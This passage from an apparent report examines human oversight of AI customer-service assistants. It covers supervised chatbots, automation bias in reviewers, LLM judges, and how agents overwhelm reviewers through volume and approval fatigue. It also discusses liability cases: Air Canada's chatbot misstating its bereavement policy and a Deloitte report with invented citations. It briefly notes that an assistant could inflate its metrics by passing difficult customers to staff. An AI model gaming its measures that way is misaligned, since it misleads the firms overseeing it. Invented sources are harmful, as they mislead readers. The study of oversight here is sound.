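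The comparisons between types are weaker evidence than the overall results. Alibaba assigned workers at random, but which chats became emotional was not random. Wang and colleagues matched chats on facts from before the model replied, such as the type of problem, the worker's past performance and the mood of the customer's first message. Some customers would have become angry with a person too, but the matching cannot identify them in the control group. It therefore compares customers who became frustrated with customers who started out in a similar mood, whether or not they later became frustrated. This probably exaggerates the harm in emotional escalations and makes the model look better in chats that went smoothly.

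A rough check supports the matching as a whole. The four rating differences, weighted by number of chats, average −0.45, close to the −0.41 from the randomised comparison. But the average would be the same if some of the harm attributed to one type was due to another.

### The chats nobody took over

Chats that the model finished alone account for about two-thirds of the average fall in ratings, because they were common and customers rated them 0.858 points lower than matched chats with a person. Emotional escalations account for less than a fifth, so a firm that improved only its handling of angry customers would leave most of the fall in place.

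Because these customers were no more likely to make contact again, Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the model's style of communication. Another possible explanation is that the monitors missed some customers who needed a person. A customer who gives up quietly triggers no transfer and may never return. Checking a random sample of the chats that were not transferred, as with chats a judge has passed, would show how many such customers the monitors miss.

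### Catching distress early

If angry customers are hard to win back, it makes sense to identify vulnerable or distressed customers sooner. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant developed at the UK bank NatWest for people reporting fraud, scams and disputed payments. It asks questions and sorts each case for the right specialist team. Alongside it, another model looks for signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to end the chat, and can direct them to a specialist phone line.

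The handover model had precision and recall above 90% in tests that used set trigger phrases. Real customers may express distress less directly, and precision also depends on the share who need a transfer. Suppose half the test messages require a transfer, and the model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Its precision is then 90%. If only 20 of 1,000 real customers need a transfer, the same model catches 18 but also transfers 98 others, so its precision falls to 16%. A bank may accept these unnecessary transfers to protect vulnerable people, but it needs enough staff to take the calls.

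Automated scoring is a poor way to monitor this kind of service. Atreya and colleagues compared an LLM judge's yes-or-no ratings with those of the bank's experts. The judge and the experts agreed 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. The 60% may be no better than chance, because two raters who each approved 80% of conversations at random would agree on 68% of them. Atreya and colleagues suggest that people may need to check emotionally sensitive cases.

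### Field evidence from newer models

At Alibaba, about 65% of the supervised chats ended up with a person. The experiment used a 2024 model, and current models would probably need a person to step in for technical problems less often. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model, but Gupta and colleagues' live tests at Nubank include assistants built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

An assistant can look better by passing difficult customers to staff. Gupta and colleagues therefore track both customer satisfaction and the self-service rate, the share of requests resolved without a person. For questions about card delivery, satisfaction rose by 37 points and self-service by 29 percentage points over an earlier version, so shifting hard cases to staff cannot explain the improvement. Later versions detected frustration and escalated sooner, but they could also order a replacement card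 themselves, so the tests do not show how much the better handover contributed.

In four of the bank's five service areas, satisfaction with the assistant was 1 to 10 points lower than with expert staff. In debt management, where customers may be under more strain, it was 23.6 points lower. These scores are not directly comparable, because staff receive the cases that the assistants pass on.

### Staffing the handover

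A small change in the assistant's performance can greatly change the work left for people. Suppose 60 customers an hour contact a firm and the assistant resolves 70% of their requests. The other 18 customers go to staff and, at ten minutes each, keep three people fully occupied. If the assistant resolves only 60%, staff receive 24 customers an hour and the firm needs four people. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026) use a mathematical model in *Learning When to Automate* to show why a firm should plan automation and staffing together. If the assistant's failures arrive faster than staff can deal with them, the queue keeps growing.

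A transfer also costs more when staff are busy, because everyone behind that customer waits longer. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove in a similar model that the assistant should keep more of the doubtful cases as the queue grows, and pass on more when it becomes less reliable. In the earlier example, if a long queue raised the cost of a transfer from £4 to £8, the confidence needed to answer would fall from 75% to 50%. For a fraud report where a wrong answer costs £200, it would fall only from 98% to 96%, so nearly all such customers would still reach a person. After a product recall, the queue may grow just as the assistant becomes less reliable. Beyond a certain point the firm needs more staff, because Wang and Rachev show that no threshold can then keep both errors and waiting times under control.

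A company must also decide whether supervisors should do other work. Alibaba's supervisors handled chats that didn't involve the model as well, and ratings for those chats rose slightly, by 0.091 points. Because these chats were about 16 times as numerous as eligible ones, the gain offset the fall in the average rating for eligible chats. If both effects stayed the same size, the overall average rating would fall once eligible chats exceeded about 18% of the total.

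Wang and colleagues think the model freed workers to concentrate on these other customers. Workers switched away from them less often, but the time spent away fell by only six seconds per chat, so attention may not be the whole explanation.

Specialised supervisors might notice trouble sooner because they would not be busy with their own customers. But they could lose touch with ordinary service work, and they would spend much of their time with customers the model had already frustrated. Lauren Lu, one of the study's authors, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that such workers should have extra training, incentives and recognition. The experiment had no group of specialised supervisors, so their advantages are untested. A firm could test them by randomly assigning some supervisors to specialise and others to keep serving their own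 customers, then comparing ratings, repeat contacts and staff turnover.

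## Do human reviewers catch the errors put in front of them?

A reviewer who reads a drafted reply before it goes out has no warning that it contains an error, whereas a worker who takes over a chat from an angry customer knows that something has gone wrong. Most drafts are fine, and the faulty ones look much the same.

Doctors who answer patients' messages do similar work. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by the medical information service epocrates, and 13 to 15 of them failed to deal with the errors adequately. Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages* reports that all but one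 sent at least one faulty reply. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

### Automation bias and wrongful override

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. One is accepting wrong output, as when a reviewer approves a draft that wrongly gives a customer 40 days to return a coat. The other is missing a problem because the software didn't flag it, as when a reviewer skips past a complaint about an overheating kettle that has no safety label.

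Reviewers also make the opposite mistake, wrongful override, when they change an output that was right. Whether review helps depends on the balance between the two:

errors after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w,

where e is the share of outputs that are wrong before review, c is the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are wrong. One reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong replies and spoils 1% of the right ones, which leaves about 30 mistakes. Another corrects 80% but spoils 5%, which leaves about 58, more than there were to begin with. A manager who counted only the mistakes each reviewer caught would prefer the second.

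### The experiment with 2,784 people

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. In the experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowd workers to check greenhouse gas figures. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which were wrong and how.

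Each participant checked ten figures. The first three were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half, to test whether first impressions lasted. The results come from the other seven figures, four of which were wrong.

Beck and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the rest only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to type corrections rejected fewer suggestions. They let more wrong figures through but overrode fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time on the task.

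The mix of right and wrong suggestions also matters. More than half of the seven figures were wrong, whereas most of a customer service assistant's replies are right. When few suggestions are wrong, reducing wrongful overrides matters more, so making suggestions slightly harder to reject could improve overall accuracy. It would still be a bad idea where a missed error does serious harm.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey beforehand, the more sceptical half were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also overrode more right ones. Attitudes can't be assigned at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. Neither the first three figures nor a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% made a meaningful difference.

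The type of error mattered far more than any of the experimental changes. People caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. One correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of people accepted it.

Crowd workers have little stake in greenhouse gas tables, so they may check them less carefully than experts would check work in their own field. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without such evidence had experts doing tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias in experts doing such tasks found a much weaker bias. Expertise probably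 helps, but the doctors in the messaging simulation were also experts doing familiar work.

### Visible and blind review

Letting reviewers see the model's label can change the reference labels they produce. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) with 410 crowd workers, who assigned themes to excerpts from community discussions. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about Covid-19 and vaccination in New York, and the researchers kept every label that at least three of the five chose.

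Without suggestions, these majorities chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. Majorities in other groups of workers, who saw GPT-4's proposals, chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The Department for Transport's tool showed a similar gap, but its two comparisons used different questions, while these used the same excerpts.

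The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data appeared in 4 excerpts without them and 19 with them. Some of the assisted labels may have been better, since people often disagreed about these themes without help. But a firm that used the assisted labels to test GPT-4 would partly be testing the model against itself. Agreement among the reviewers would not reveal this problem, because the suggestions increased agreement too. All five people agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions and 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

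A smaller study found much less difference between checking a model's labels and labelling without seeing them. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two people checked a model's labels for the emotions that 40 Polish texts might evoke. Agreement between the two people, and between each person and the model, was 70% to 80%. When the same people labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The researchers therefore made the model's labels visible for the next 160 texts.

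That comparison used only two people and 40 texts, so it is weak evidence either way. The annotators also did the visible round first, so they may have picked up the model's patterns before they worked blind. A firm can avoid this by running the blind round first or by giving the two versions to different people.

The studies also found different effects on time. Schroeder and colleagues' workers were no faster with suggestions, taking 66 to 91 seconds per New York excerpt compared with 54 without, although they spent part of that time answering an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Langner and colleagues' annotators had to set 24 yes-or-no emotion and sentiment labels for each text, so starting from completed answers probably saved them more work.

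### Hiding doubtful answers

If wrong suggestions mislead people, a firm might show only those that are likely to be right. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians decided whether each patient needed treatment for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of the three.

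Each participant handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the software hid the wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed a message saying that the model was leaving the decision to the clinician. The table shows the results for the conditions on which the software would have hidden the prediction.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
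|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Some clinicians may have read a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean that. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the change.

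This matters for any system that labels the easy items and leaves the rest to people. If a model marks two safety problems in a long complaint and leaves the field for a third blank because its confidence is low, the reader may assume that the third problem is absent. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests that practice may help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

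### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

Firms that add human review usually hope that a person and an AI together will do better than either alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that tested this, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). When people were better than the AI, the combination scored 0.46 higher than people alone. When the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the losses came in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains, and that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

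Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on people working with it. People working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The second comparison also slightly understates how well people and AI do together in small experiments, because chance helps decide which of the two looks better alone. Still, the two analyses reached similar results from almost entirely different studies.

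Combining separate human and model judgements doesn't necessarily help either. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a study of forecasts about business ventures, found that combining the best human forecaster's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model alone.

People may do better when they talk with the model than when they judge its finished answer. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with a model. They got 55.5% right alone. GPT-4o got 71% right alone, and working with it raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B got 39% right alone but still raised people's accuracy by 16 points. People improved even on questions that the model could not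 answer alone.

Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received advice and an explanation but could not reply. On every question where the advice was wrong, people who received it did worse than people working alone. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement they could have made by always choosing correctly between the advice and their own judgement.

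Approving a drafted reply is much more like receiving advice than having a conversation. But the two experiments used different people, questions and kinds of AI, so they don't prove that conversation caused the difference. A firm can find out how well review works on its own task by comparing error rates on the same sample for the model alone, staff alone and staff reviewing the model's output. If the model alone does best, the firm may use its staff better by giving them separate work. In the 2026 analysis, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better than other combinations, although the experiments differed in other ways too.

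### Judging before seeing the model's answer

The most direct way to keep a model's output from swaying reviewers is to have them record their own answer before seeing it. For audit samples and reference labels, this is usually worth the extra time. If a check takes one minute with the output visible and 50% longer when done blind, 400 blind checks take ten hours instead of just under seven.

Approving replies this way is harder, because a draft saves no time if the reviewer writes a full answer first. The reviewer can instead note the decisive fact, such as "30 days", before opening the draft.

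*Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people think first reduced over-reliance on AI, but users rated them less favourably than easier designs. User ratings are therefore a poor way to choose a review screen. Workers studied by Schroeder and colleagues felt more confident when they had the model's suggestions, even though the suggestions pulled their labels towards the model's.

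Requiring approval does not guarantee that anyone checks the output. Islam and colleagues built a tool for writing literature reviews that would not continue until the user approved each stage. After about 15 minutes with it, 35% of 63 users rated their trust in its summaries without further human checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings were self-reported, and the study did not measure whether users checked the summaries.

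### Planting known errors

A firm can slip drafts with known errors into the review queue and count how many of those errors the reviewers catch. Suppose they catch 35 of 50 planted errors and also find 70 real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the reviewers caught about 70% of them, so there were about 100 real errors and about 30 got through. With 50 planted errors, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 122. The firm could also add drafts it knows are correct, to measure how often reviewers make them worse.

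The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of mistyped digits but only 31% of errors about the rules, so a firm that planted only typing mistakes would greatly overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. The firm also pays for the time spent reading fake drafts and needs a reliable way to keep those drafts from reaching customers.

Planted errors may do little to make reviewers more alert. Participants who started with three wrong figures in a row were no better at catching later errors than those who started with three right ones. But nobody told them what they had missed, and such feedback might help.

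### Showing the evidence beside each claim

Showing the relevant sentence of the returns policy next to a draft saves the reviewer a search. In the 2026 meta-analysis, AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but they did not protect the people in Riedl and Weidmann's second data set when the advice was wrong.

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have the full evidence in front of them. Beck and colleagues put the source table and the reporting rules on the same screen as each suggestion, and people still missed most of the errors that involved the rules. A citation can make review worse if people take its presence as a sign of accuracy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research that notes this habit. It is safer to display the cited passage and ask the reviewer to confirm a specific fact in it.

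This doesn't help with what a draft leaves out. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, points out that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing. For common types of reply, a firm could give reviewers a short list of what the reply must contain.

### Limiting the workload

Careful review can work well when people have time for it. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a separate simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note.

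*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* lists time pressure as one factor that makes clinicians more likely to accept wrong suggestions. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who spent longer caught more errors, after adjustment for other factors, but they also overrode more right answers. Participants chose their own pace, so the result doesn't show what limiting workload would achieve. They took an average of 48 seconds to check one number against one table, while a reviewer who has to approve 200 replies an hour has 18 seconds for each.

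Good review can take more time than the draft saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the replies themselves. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. A firm can reduce reviewers' workload without losing useful review by not generating drafts that nobody needs.

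### Freedom to override, and who does the reviewing

If reviewers have to justify each rejection, or managers count rejections against them, approving is the easy choice. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide whether an output is wrong and another correct it, so that rejecting an output creates no extra work for the first group. Judging by their results, a firm that does this should expect to catch more errors but also to reject more correct outputs, so the second group needs permission to restore the original.

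Training reviewers and letting them override AI doesn't ensure that they catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with doctors who had studied how to use AI and were free to ignore or reject its suggestions. According to a newsletter by Patel, doctors who received suggestions with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those whose suggestions were all correct. Both groups had AI, so the gap shows the effect of wrong suggestions compared with correct ones. It doesn't show that the doctors would have done better without AI, or that their training was useless.

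The staff who do a job best themselves may not be the best reviewers. Riedl and Weidmann estimated that at least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with AI was unrelated to their ability to answer questions alone. A firm can test candidates on drafts with known errors before assigning them to review. Choosing only people who distrust AI would probably reduce missed errors but lead reviewers to override more correct outputs.

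### Can anyone keep up with agents?

An agent that handles refunds may look up the order, read the policy, calculate the amount, issue the payment and write to the customer. If it handles 500 refunds a day in 12 steps each, it takes 6,000 steps a day. Checking each step for 48 seconds would take 80 hours.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents keep people from reviewing effectively by producing plans, reasoning and records of their actions faster than anyone can read them. Agents also ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. People who rarely do the work themselves also lose the skill they need to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators are least prepared when the system fails and they are needed. Careless approvals may also end up in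 training data and train later models to treat the mistakes as acceptable.

The arithmetic of volume is hard to dispute, but the claims about fatigue and loss of skill are less well supported. The evidence on fatigue with agents relies partly on developers' own accounts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that the studies it covered seldom mentioned loss of skill and had not tested it systematically over time.

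Mitchell and colleagues still support oversight. They want software that makes people pause at important points, and employers that rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and give them practice at the underlying work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly treat oversight as a job that an organisation has to assign, train people for and give enough time. They warn that a badly designed role can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. For the refund agent, this might mean holding large payments for approval and having people review a random sample of completed cases in full.

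Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week between students and an AI assistant, and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found the workload tolerable and had a good deal of control over how they did the work. But they also found it repetitive, felt cut off from the students and from each other, and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything.

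The researchers redesigned the screen partway through. A filter made the work more interesting by letting tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on, and being able to share cases gave them a sense of working together. The study shows that people can find parts of this work worthwhile, but it did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, and five conversations a week is far fewer than a contact centre would expect.

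The new screen did not resolve the tutors' doubts about whether their work mattered. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before it affected students, and used it to update the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for this, because reviewers need to see their corrections change what the system does.

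## Who answers for a wrong output, and what human involvement does the law require?

When a reviewer approves a wrong reply, or nobody reviews it, either the customer or the firm bears the loss. Courts and tribunals have decided few such cases. In the best known, a Canadian airline had to compensate a customer for wrong information from its chatbot. Other laws require human involvement in some automated decisions, but they cover less than many firms assume.

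### The Air Canada case

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued" (Civil Resolution Tribunal, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024), but it linked to a page stating that the airline does not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

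The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to trust one page over another or to check each against the rest.

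The airline's lack of evidence also hurt its case. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chat, but the airline didn't produce the contract terms it relied on, so Rivers rejected that defence. The airline offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so he accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way, before taxes and charges.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. He calculated the damages from a total of $1,630.36 for the two flights, but the fares listed in his decision add up to $1,640.36, so the award seems to be $10 too low.

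The *Moffatt v. Air Canada* decision has little formal force because it came from a small claims tribunal whose rulings do not bind the courts. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. Hedley (2024), in an email to fellow legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "low-level" and its analysis rather superficial. Barry Sookman's *moffatt v air canada a misrepresentation by an ai chatbot* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

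Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but he did not say how much testing or review would have been enough. A firm that had tested its assistant thoroughly and checked a random sample of replies every week could argue that a rare mistake was not negligent. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed, but a firm would struggle to make it without records of its checks.

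### Later rulings

Lawyers still treat *Moffatt* as the reference case for customer service. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, October 2026) opens with it to discuss whether a South African company could be responsible for its chatbot's misleading statements. The main rulings since *Moffatt* concern false statements about third parties, and they reach different conclusions.

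In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that the model could be wrong and did not believe the claim, and Walters could not show that it had harmed him.

In June 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the summaries had linked two publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources made that connection. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and that they can check the sources. The court rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. The ruling may not be final. *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors* (Texas Guardian,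 2026), a reprint of an RT article, reports that Google planned to appeal.

A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" therefore helped one defendant but not the other. It would probably do little to protect a shop whose assistant misstates the returns policy, because a customer who asks a shop about its own rules has good reason to believe the answer. The Georgia journalist, by contrast, was sceptical and could check the output against the original lawsuit.

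### The Deloitte refund

Errors in analysis can also cost money, but any dispute is more likely to be about a contract. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in July 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

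A corrected version, published in October, cut the reference list from 141 entries to 127 and disclosed that Deloitte had used a GPT-4o-based tool licensed by the department. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

Neither side explained at the time who had checked the draft, or how. Checking that a cited article exists takes a few minutes, so it seems unlikely that a person had checked every reference. The recommendations may well have been sound, but a reader who finds invented sources cannot easily tell which of the other findings rest on real evidence.

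No court ruled on the matter, so it shows what a client can negotiate, not what the law requires. The clearest change was the disclosure in the corrected report. A client can ask for more in the original contract, including that the supplier disclose any use of a model, name the person who checked each citation and figure, and correct errors at its own expense.

### Review before a decision takes effect

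If an automated system refuses a customer's refund, different laws govern whether a person must check the decision before the firm sends it, whether the customer can challenge it afterwards, and whether she can talk to a person. A firm that complies with one of these laws may still breach another.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known law on oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

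Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk uses, the amount of oversight depends on the risk, the context and how independently the system works.

Most customer service falls outside these rules. The high-risk list in the Act's Annex III covers uses such as screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing health insurance and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. It does not include chatbots that answer questions about returns or models that sort complaints by topic. If a bank's assistant also assessed loan applicants' creditworthiness, that function could be high-risk. Because the classification depends more on the use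 than on the technology, a firm should check again whenever it gives an assistant a new function.

Article 50 places a lighter duty on developers of ordinary chatbots, who must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

The Act as passed in 2024 applied its high-risk rules to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules to 2 December 2027 at the latest for those uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A firm with a high-risk system should therefore take its deadlines from the latest consolidated text.

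### The right to contest a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied across industries since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone credit would normally have such an effect, but refusing a refund on a £60 coat probably would not.

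Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These rights apply after the decision, so a firm can comply without human review beforehand.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities have advised that a token gesture, such as an employee clicking "approve" on every refusal, is not enough to avoid the rule, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend,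 so a human signature at the end does not necessarily take the process outside the rule.

The text of this right is also changing. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The UK, which had kept the article after leaving the EU, replaced it through its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new British rules permit more automated decisions but keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. They define a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement.

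### The right to reach a person

Neither European law gives much help to a customer who only wants to talk to a person, because she may have no significant decision to contest. Two recent American measures address this directly.

| | California's AB 1609 | New York City's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Proposed on 20 October 2026 |
| Businesses covered | Those with more than $500 million in revenue | Any company doing business in the city |
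| Access to a person | Within 15 minutes of a request, or a call back | One step to join a queue, or an alternative such as a contact form |
| Fines | Up to $5,000 per violation, according to PYMNTS | $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 after that |

California's law is stricter about time but covers only large companies. Under the version amended in April 2026, summarised in the California Assembly's *AB 1609* (2026), a business must make a "good faith effort" to meet the 15-minute limit, which applies during a ten-hour period of regular business hours. Certain utilities are exempt. A committee analysis for the California Assembly adds that a business must offer a simple way to ask for a person, estimate the wait, let the customer choose between text, email and phone, and offer a later appointment as an alternative. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1609*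 (2026) lists a ban on presenting a chatbot as human.

These documents describe the bill before it became law, so a company should check each detail against the final text. This includes the fines, because *AB 1609*, a page on the bill tracker GovBuddy, lists a maximum of $10,000.

An earlier version of the bill set a five-minute limit, which Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called too rigid. The longer limit and the option of a call back partly address this objection, since a company can handle a sudden rush without hiring for its busiest hour. But the limit covers only how quickly someone answers, so a company could meet it with staff who have no power to issue a refund.

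New York City's proposed rule would apply wherever technology does all or substantially all of the communicating, so it would cover old-fashioned phone menus as well as chatbots. Companies would have to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with an automated system. They would also have to avoid repeatedly sending people to unhelpful menus or giving them irrelevant or wrong answers (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).

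According to *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026), the city would presume a violation if a company offered no route to human help, though the company could try to rebut the presumption. The route would have to take a single step, such as pressing 0, and come with an estimated wait. If nobody was available or the queue was unreasonably long, the company could offer one of seven alternatives, such as a phone number or a message with a promised reply time, so the rule would not guarantee an immediate conversation with a person.

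The proposal would also require companies to count, at least once a year, how many automated conversations resolved the problem without a transfer, and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second figure is a useful check on the first because it includes some customers whose problems the system only appeared to solve. It would miss customers who gave up and those who came back after four days, whom Alibaba's seven-day measure of repeat contact would have caught.

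Brinsa reports that under another clause, which goes beyond customer service, relying on a technology would be no defence to violating any law that the city's consumer agency enforces. The clause would add to the agency's rules the principle that Rivers applied to Air Canada.

The rule is not yet law. The city scheduled a hearing for 19 November, and the agency's commissioner, Samuel Levine, said the start date would depend on how many comments the agency received. Companies would then get a transition period. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published two days before the hearing, still listed the rule as proposed. It also explains that the agency needs a rule because it currently cannot challenge an "unconscionable" business practice until it completes a lengthy rulemaking process. A bill introduced on 12 November would let the agency act faster.

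### Does a required human only absorb the blame?

Critics of these laws argue that the human they require may protect the organisation more than the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator protects its reputation by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

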